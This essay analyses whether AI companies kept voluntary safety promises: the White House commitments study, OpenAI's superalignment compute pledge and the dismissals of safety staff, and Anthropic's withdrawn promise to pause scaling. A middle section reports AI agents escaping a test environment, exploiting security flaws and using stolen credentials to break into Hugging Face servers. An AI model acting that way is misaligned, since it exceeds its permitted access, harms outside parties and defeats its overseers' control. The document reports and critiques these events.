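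Several people defended the pledge to Transformer as a good first step that was quicker and more flexible than legislation, and said it let policymakers see how possible rules worked before writing them into law. That is a reasonable case for a temporary measure, but it depends on someone assessing the results.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether all 16 signatories had kept their promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which they call an indicator, producing 480 scores of 1 or 0 across the 16 companies. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For questions about a particular model, they assessed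 the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores therefore describe a generation of models that the companies have long since replaced.

One indicator comes from the promise to protect model weights, under which companies agreed to set up a "robust insider threat detection program". Such a programme is meant to catch employees who try to steal or leak the weights. The researchers required public documents showing that the company runs one for its own models or AI services. They collected each company's main policies and technical reports, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Two of them separately scored every company, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

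Anthropic scored 1 because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme. Meta scored 0 because it had stated only an intention. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce sell related security services to other businesses, but scored 0 because they did not clearly say they used these services to protect their own AI. The researchers found no evidence for OpenAI. Palantir, which builds software around other companies' models, scored 1 without any evidence because it does not develop frontier models.

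Salesforce sells protection against disloyal employees, so it probably has some itself. The researchers scored this indicator from public evidence and did not inspect any security systems. A company received a 1 if they found adequate evidence and a 0 if they did not.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, since roughly half of the final scores were 1s. The scoring was much more consistent than guesswork but still left a lot to judgement. Cohere, for example, got a point for reporting its model's limitations because it listed the languages the model supports. OpenAI described several safety problems with o1 but got no point because the researchers did not think the description was comprehensive.

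### The results

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. In their published abstract, Wang and colleagues give the average as 52%; other versions of the paper have 53% or 54%. The companies did much better on some promises than on others:

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
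|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% (or 23%) |

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

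The last row has two figures because the study scores Palantir inconsistently. The headline result counts Palantir as a zero, giving an average of 17% on protecting weights, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. By either figure, this promise had the least public evidence behind it.

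The 92% figure for marking AI-generated content is also misleading. Half of the companies got full marks because their flagship models did not produce sound or images. Four of Inflection's 11 points were for watermarks it did not need. Leaving out all the points that companies received by default lowers the overall average only slightly, to about 50%.

The scores for rewarding people who report flaws are probably too harsh. The pledge let companies either set up a new reward programme or add AI systems to an existing one. Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate indicators, so Google, which had added AI systems to its existing programme, got only half marks despite keeping its promise. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept this promise, and the average rises from 34% to 50%. However, OpenAI got full marks based on a 2023 document, although Stein-Perlman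 had said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models.

The researchers could also be generous, giving credit for any step in the right direction even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

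Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for other signatories. The two comparisons are nearly the same because Inflection was the only July signatory outside the forum. Membership itself also earned two of the 30 points, which accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 33-point gap.

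Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, these companies resemble the sincere firm in a Spence-style model, which signs because it already does most of what the pledge requires. A customer or regulator could then learn something useful about a company from its high score, but could not conclude that the pledge had changed anything.

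### Is silence a broken promise?

The main objection to the study is that it counts a promise as broken if a company has published nothing about keeping it. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them. A company may also have good reasons not to publish, since a detailed account of how it guards its model weights would help a thief, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government.

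Wang and colleagues accept all of this but argue that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because they made these promises publicly to the White House and have spoken in favour of transparency. A company can also raise its score by publishing more. At least one company met each of the indicators on protecting weights, which suggests that others could reveal as much without risking their security.

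This is a good argument about what companies owe the public, but it does not make a missing document evidence of a broken promise. How much a reader should infer from silence depends on how often companies disclose the kind of safeguard in question. Suppose half of all companies have a certain safeguard, and 95% of those that have it say so. If a company says nothing, the chance that it has the safeguard falls from 50% to about 5%. If only 20% of those that have it say so, the chance falls to about 44%.

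A reward programme for outsiders cannot work unless outsiders know about it, so a zero there is strong evidence that the company has no such programme, or not much of one. Insider threat detection can largely work without public disclosure. The low scores for protecting model weights are therefore weak evidence about how well companies protect them, and better evidence that the public has almost no way to tell.

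The researchers recommend that future pledges name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also recommend that each company publish a report, for instance six months after signing, on what it has done and whether the pledge changed its behaviour.

### Asking the companies directly

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments or a February 2024 accord on AI and elections, or both, and asked for a written account of their progress. It later published the replies.

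Most of the job titles in the emails are in policy and public affairs, partly because the Brennan Center had sent several of its requests to press offices. OpenAI's reply came from its head of US and Canada policy, and Palantir's came from its director of privacy and civil liberties. Amazon (2025) replied twelve days late, after a manager in policy communications had apologized for "multiple unexpected absences". Microsoft had signed both agreements but wrote only about elections.

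Google and OpenAI gave long lists of projects under each of the eight promises. Some were substantial, such as OpenAI's account of giving the American and British AI safety institutes early access to o1. Others were closer to advertising. Under the promise to help citizens understand AI, OpenAI listed stories about how the job site Indeed and the drug company Moderna use its products. Google mentioned that a business magazine had named it World Changing Company of the Year. In its passage on security, Amazon described how it protects customers' data but did not mention model weights, the subject of the promise.

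The smaller companies were sometimes more revealing. Eighteen months after promising outside testing, Inflection admitted that it had no formal watermarking system and was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models. Stability AI reported that it had hired its first chief information security officer in March 2024 and started an internal red-teaming programme that June. It took both steps after signing, so they are better evidence of change than most of what the larger companies listed, though it might have taken them anyway. Palantir pointed out that most of the commitments were for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, which was not its main business. It said that it was following the spirit of the commitments.

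Inflection's reply is also relevant to the dispute about silence. Wang and colleagues had given the company zero on all three indicators for protecting weights. In January 2025, just after their cut-off, Inflection told the Brennan Center that it encrypted its weights and allowed only staff who had passed extra background checks to handle them. If that was true, at least some of the zeros misrepresented the company's practices. But Inflection was willing to share this information for a public report, so secrecy can't have been the reason it hadn't published it before.

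Nobody checked whether what the companies reported was true. The Brennan Center eventually rated companies, but only on the elections accord. *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains in its methods appendix that the ratings assumed good faith and accepted the companies' written claims. Even by that lenient standard, many companies' reports were too vague to earn full marks.

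Companies were also more likely to answer a senator than a research institute. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85% of the accord's 27 signatories gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Only 12 (44%) replied to the Brennan Center. A senator can make more trouble for a company, which may partly explain the difference, but the Brennan Center also asked several months later, and some companies may have felt they had already answered.

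Changes in government may also matter. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported that only a handful of companies would comment publicly on whether they were keeping the promises they had made to Biden.

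## OpenAI's promises as judged by its own staff

OpenAI's staff could often see whether the company was keeping its promises, while the Brennan Center had to rely on OpenAI's own account of its safety work. Since 2024, some staff have told the public what they saw.

### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House pledge, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. Its leaders would be Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute is computing power, and AI researchers can rarely get enough of it. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and would provide the compute over that period.

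This promise had a number, a purpose and a deadline, which makes it more precise than most of what the companies told the White House. But the words "to date" limited it to a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was growing quickly. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 50, 100, 200 and 400 units over the next four years, the promised 20 units would be less than 3% of the 750 it used. A reader who remembered only "20%" would expect 150 units.

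In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it never got close to the promised 20% of compute. Nobody had told the team how to count the 20%, which could have meant equal amounts each year or very little until the fourth year. On the second reading OpenAI had not yet broken its promise, but researchers can hardly plan their work around compute that might arrive in 2027.

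Sutskever and Leike had resigned in the middle of that month. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer post that Altman also signed, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended its record and said the company would accept release delays if safety required them. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team and moved its members into other research groups, saying this would integrate their work more deeply.

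That August, Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". This let OpenAI count safety work on existing products, which the 2023 announcement had treated as separate. The new version also dropped "to date", which could make the promised total much larger. Altman gave no figures for what OpenAI had devoted so far. The gap between the announcement and the team's experience looks like decoupling.

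Two people who led the same team left with surprisingly different messages. Sutskever may have been more hopeful, but *Vox* revealed that same week that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Until it did, outsiders had no good way to tell whether a former employee who didn't criticise the company was satisfied or had promised not to.

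The following month, as Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, current and former staff of the two companies published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements made this harder. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and that staff could already raise concerns through an anonymous hotline.

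### What OpenAI was writing in the meantime

Wilfley and colleagues studied OpenAI's vocabulary up to July 2025, so their study shows how the company described itself during these events. They listed 75 concepts, merged the different forms of each word, and counted how often each concept appeared each year. They then used software to group common two- and three-word phrases by meaning, and labelled the groups by hand. They also read the texts that contained some form of the word "ethics", including 30 research publications, to see how the word was used.

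These are some of their counts for the articles on OpenAI's website:

| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| governance | 1 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The table gives raw counts, so some of the growth may be due to OpenAI publishing more. Comparing words within a year avoids that problem. In 2022 "alignment" appeared almost as often as "safe" and "safety", but by 2024 those two words were 17 times as common as "alignment".

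Word counts can also mislead when a word has two meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, far more than in the years around 2020, but mostly in its technical sense of the rule by which a program chooses its next action. Later, OpenAI used the word mainly for rules about people and products. The researchers noticed the difference by looking at phrases such as "policy gradient".

OpenAI's "Ethics & Safety" tag was a poor guide to content. Only seven of the 52 research articles with that tag used the word "ethics" in the text. The publications that used the word most tended to have outside co-authors. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) used it the most, with 12 mentions. One of its authors was Jasmine Wang, then an intern and later one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

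Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and that this favoured technical and compliance staff over people who work on justice or the effects on society. The evidence that ethics was absorbed is strong, at least for the website. But the claim about which staff were favoured concerns influence inside the company, and the researchers did not interview anyone there or look at budgets or hiring.

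OpenAI wrote more about safety in 2024 than in any other year, and in the same year it closed its superalignment team after both leaders resigned. Only insiders could say what happened to the team's requests for chips, and a reader would need to know that to tell whether the writing reflected growing concern or served to hide a lack of it.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

By 2026 the complaints were about security and monitoring. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

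The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which Business Standard reprinted, describes e-mails that two employees had sent to top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. Independent researchers also told the newspaper that they had found ways to read staff messages and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly when people report problems.

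The e-mails are better evidence than most staff complaints because the employees wrote them before the incident, so hindsight cannot have shaped them. But executives at a large company receive many warnings, most of them about things that never happen, and it is unclear whether the measures these two employees wanted would have stopped the agents. The claim that nothing changed also comes from the employees, who might not have known about every precaution.

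OpenAI's own technical report on the breach, published in August, offers some support. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the company's admission that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Those signs appeared weeks before the breach and are separate from the staff e-mails. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is more credible than a complaint or a denial.

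Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed similar escapes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the newspaper's reporting. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced model and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, both much greater sacrifices than issuing a statement of concern.

Critics who already distrusted the company felt the e-mails settled the matter. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, called the episode exactly the nightmare he had been warning about for three years. He wanted new management and predicted that the newspaper's headline would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued. Lawsuits over the incident may make the rest of the correspondence public, which would be a better basis for judging the executives than the excerpts.

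In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and several former employees were not surprised. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its approach.

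If these accounts are right, they help show whether OpenAI lacked certain safeguards or had just not published them. The study of the White House commitments could not show which was true.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined internal records and published a report in late August. On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. About three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Wang; Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; and Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation.

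On 8 October, the three posted online a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies giving their account. OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The table also draws on the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and on two news reports, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

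| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke its information policies more than once. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". | The reasons were a pretext. Balesni believes they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. |
| Did they tell outsiders too much? | They mishandled information, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. | Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared intellectual property. |
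| What about the executive's e-mail? | It has given no details in public. | Wang had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
| Can staff still raise concerns? | Yes. An internal memo says OpenAI does not dismiss people for that. | Former colleagues are now afraid to speak. |
| Will outside evaluators keep their access? | Yes. OpenAI agrees with the researchers' recommendations. | OpenAI may use the dismissals as an excuse to restrict it. |

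Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers do not deny that Korbak spoke to METR, that Balesni shared material outside the company or that Wang opened the message. They say they had permission, or that it was an accident. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". In that situation, someone could break a rule while honestly trying to follow it, and a manager could sincerely think the breach was serious.

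OpenAI's case would be easier to believe if it had been more specific. An employer can tell a former employee what the misconduct was, even if it has good legal reasons not to publish it. Korbak says he was told only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, with no dates or examples and nothing in writing. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR.

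The researchers' case also has gaps. They deny leaking to *The Information*, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. They argue that the article damaged their own effort to get rival companies to agree on limits to models that humans cannot monitor. It is plausible that they had no motive to leak, but outsiders cannot check this or see what Balesni sent to other companies.

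Whether Altman keeps his promise to outside evaluators may be the best way to judge what the dismissals meant. This is fairly easy to check, since METR and similar groups know what access they have and do not work for OpenAI. If they get the access Altman described, the researchers' worst fear was wrong, whatever the reason for dismissing them.

### How far to trust an insider

Staff testimony carries weight mainly because insiders know things that others do not, and because they often lose money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Few people would risk that much for a complaint they did not believe. He kept the shares after OpenAI changed its terms, but he could not have known this would happen when he refused.

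Employees who speak sincerely can still be wrong about the company as a whole. Members of the superalignment team knew what compute they had asked for and not received, but they may not have known how much other safety teams were using or what the leadership had planned for 2027.

Discontented people are also the most likely to talk to reporters. In a company of 5,000, if one person in 1,000 would complain no matter how well the company behaved, a diligent reporter could find five sources, as many as Reuters had. The number of critics therefore proves little by itself. It is harder to explain away the 394 OpenAI employees who, according to Korbak and colleagues, signed a petition in favour of "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety can catch up. But those employees were expressing a worry about the whole industry, not accusing OpenAI of breaking a promise.

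Both OpenAI's critics and its defenders have personal interests that may bias their judgments. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks of leaving, and Sutskever founded an AI company of his own. People who have just lost their jobs would naturally prefer to think that they did nothing wrong. Current staff who own shares get richer if the public trusts OpenAI, so their praise deserves at least as much suspicion. Confidentiality makes this problem worse, because loyal employees are no freer than critics to publish internal documents, even ones that would refute a charge.

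Silence from staff can also be evidence that OpenAI has kept its word, provided that staff feel able to speak. Suppose ten employees know about a broken promise and each has a 10% chance of going public. The chance that at least one does so is about 65%. If the dismissals frighten them enough to cut each person's chance to 2%, it falls to about 18%, and a year without public complaints from staff would then be much weaker evidence.

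## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal

OpenAI's superalignment team could not easily prove that the company had broken its promise, because nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made a much more detailed promise in September 2023. It said it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic had never announced a pause under this promise when it publicly withdrew it in February 2026 and explained its decision at length.

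### Levels, tests and a pause

Anthropic (2023) called the document its Responsible Scaling Policy. "Scaling" means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning cases where an AI model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A model's level depended on what it could do, and each level came with its own safeguards:

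| Level | What a model at this level can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2, including Anthropic's best model in 2023 | Shows early signs of danger, such as advice on bioweapons that is too unreliable to use | Protect the weights from opportunistic thieves, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and test for signs of ASL-3 |
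| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself | Make theft unlikely for anyone but a state, and costly even for a state; release the model only if experts try to get dangerous help from it and fail |
| ASL-4 and above | To be defined later | To be defined later |

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models that it could not yet safeguard to the required level.

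The policy also set out how Anthropic would notice a dangerous model in time. It measured a model's size in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. Anthropic would test a model each time this figure grew fourfold, and it aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous size. If a model became dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests would start to give warnings at 100. A model that passed at 99 would be tested again at 396 and fail, still well below the dangerous size.

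After a warning, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If so, staff would write a better test and resume training. Otherwise training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down access to the weights and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which an insincere company would probably not do.

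Many readers saw the pause as the central part of the policy, and Anthropic encouraged that reading. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's call for such policies, described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

### How the exceptions grew

The 2023 policy had one exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected competitors' conduct as a justification, writing that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

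The second version, from October 2024, largely reversed that footnote. The new wording remained in version 2.2, the last before Anthropic removed the promise. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its safeguards if another leading developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to regulate.

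This exception was in footnote 17. When Anthropic published the second version, it said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and it did not list the new exception among the most notable changes. A reader who relied on that summary would have thought the promise was as strong as before.

Anthropic also weakened two other requirements shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 it had promised to work out tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May. That same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to prevent theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic defended the first change by arguing that dangerous abilities did not arrive in neat levels, and the second by arguing that very few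 employees could steal a model anyway. Those reasons may be good, and people often discover which rules are badly designed only when they have to follow them. But a promise is less reliable if the company tends to revise it just before it becomes hard to keep.

### What replaced the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has no general promise to pause. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the entire industry should do. It promises to keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections, which are meant to keep its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, which the old policy required for the most advanced models, is now a recommendation to the industry.

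The new version also added reporting requirements. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap that lists its goals and its progress towards them, though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its public models and the riskier unreleased ones, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Independent experts must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. Anthropic's own leaders and trustees decide whether a report meets those conditions. In the February version, "highly capable" meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

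Some promises to delay also survived, but they apply only to highly capable models and depend on Anthropic's competitors:

| Situation | 2023 policy | May 2025 policy | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
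| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, or lower the required safeguards | No promise |

The bottom row matters most, because several companies are building models of similar power and they are unlikely all to be careful.

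On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, as current. Changes since February have been fairly small. A sentence added in April says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has made no promise to. This does not oblige Anthropic to pause. A stronger change lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of Anthropic's board, demand an external review of a Risk Report, and requires the Trust to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic also stopped sharing completely unredacted reports with all its regular staff, and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead.

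### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society comes from all AI developers together, so a promise about one company's models may not address that danger. If a careful company stops while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace. The careful company also falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence other developers. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

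In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that this would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic added that governments were more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that a company might be unable to reach the strongest level of security without a state's help. It wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

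The logic of the main argument is sound, but whether it favours carrying on depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a careful company's models add 2 points of risk a year and those of two careless rivals add 5 each, for a total of 12. If the careful company pauses, its 2 points disappear, but the rivals may become more dangerous because they gain its customers and can no longer copy its safety methods. The pause does harm if their risk rises to 7 points each, for a total of 14, but helps if it rises only to 5.5 each, for a total of 11. Anthropic has to make this estimate about itself, and an enormous amount of its money depends on the answer.

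Every other developer can make the same argument. If three companies each think they are the careful one, none of them will pause. Anthropic also knew about competition when it made the promise. In a 2023 footnote, it refused to use competitors' behaviour as an excuse because it wanted to avoid "a race to the bottom". Since then, though, the politics had changed and it had become clearer how hard it is to judge thresholds.

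Later events suggest that when one company pauses briefly, others may pause too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, and Anthropic for several, after their models had attacked or misused outside systems. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. The companies' situation looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, at least for pauses of a few weeks after an embarrassing incident. A year-long pause would be a much harder test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions"; predictability was the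 main thing the old promise had offered.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal that the Centre for the Governance of AI hosts on its website, describes how developers could pause together. A developer whose model fails a danger test stops certain work and tells the others, who then stop related work too. They all resume only once they have adequate precautions. In its simplest version the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure. By June 2026 Anthropic publicly favoured something similar. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted its view that "it would be good for the world to have the option" to slow or pause development. That week OpenAI took the position that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace.

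### How people read the change

The general press mostly reported the change as a retreat. *Time* presented it as Anthropic dropping the central pledge of its main safety policy. The change came in the same week that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models peaked, so some readers suspected a connection. Someone who read only the headlines would have correctly learned that the promise was gone, but probably not that the existing protections remained or that the promise had contained an exception since 2024.

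People who follow AI safety closely knew the history and were often angrier. Some had understood the pause as binding and felt that Anthropic had let them believe it. Others disputed how the company now described the old policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the old commitments to pause "implied". That word has some basis, since the best-known sentence in the 2023 policy states that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause". But a few pages later Anthropic wrote directly, "We commit to pause training".

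The most detailed favourable reading is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in a personal capacity. They admit that their first reaction was "rather negative". They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argued that a real pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have spurred others to tackle the problem together, whereas a Risk Report that admits to high risk while defending a release would alarm people less.

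On a closer reading they changed their minds. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which in its own view would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option. They had never thought a pause likely, so they had less to lose from the promise's removal than readers who had believed it.

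They approved, but still thought that Anthropic would be assessing its own work, and that a company which believes only collective action can work should lobby harder for regulation than Anthropic did. They also thought it could have made more unconditional promises, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the goals in its roadmap.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

In 2023, Anthropic's promise to pause was close to unconditional. The emergency exception was for rogue states and imminent catastrophe, and ordinary rivalry between American companies would not have qualified. Williams and Freund are right that the later exception made the commitments "conditional in principle", but this applies only from October 2024. People who read the 2023 policy when it came out were correct to take the pause as a firm commitment.

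It is harder to show that Anthropic broke the promise. To break it, Anthropic would have had to reach the point at which it should pause and carry on, and there is no public evidence that it did this before February 2026. The old policy also let the board change the rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as Anthropic published the changes before they took effect. Anyone who relied on the promise could have known this. Anthropic therefore seems to have revised the promise legitimately under the policy's own terms.

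That defence is weaker than it appears. Anthropic told readers in 2023 that it expected most updates to be "incremental", yet it describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite". More importantly, a promise to pause is meant to bind the company when it would rather not pause. If the company can cancel the promise as that moment approaches, outsiders can learn from it what the company intends today, but very little about what it will do under pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals pressed ahead, "has not yet arisen", but it withdrew the promise because that situation looked likely.

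Some people may also have acted on the promise. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If that practice was the promise to pause, a recruit who turned down a better offer has a fair complaint, even if the board followed every rule. It is probably wrong to say that Anthropic broke the promise, but readers can reasonably trust its other long-term promises less now.

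### Is the new policy more honest?

The new policy is clearer, at least about pausing. Its introduction, instead of a footnote, makes clear that Anthropic was no longer willing to guarantee that it would stop alone. The change could also make the company more candid about danger. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could mean an expensive pause, which gave staff a reason to find that it hadn't, whereas now they can report a high risk without having to stop.

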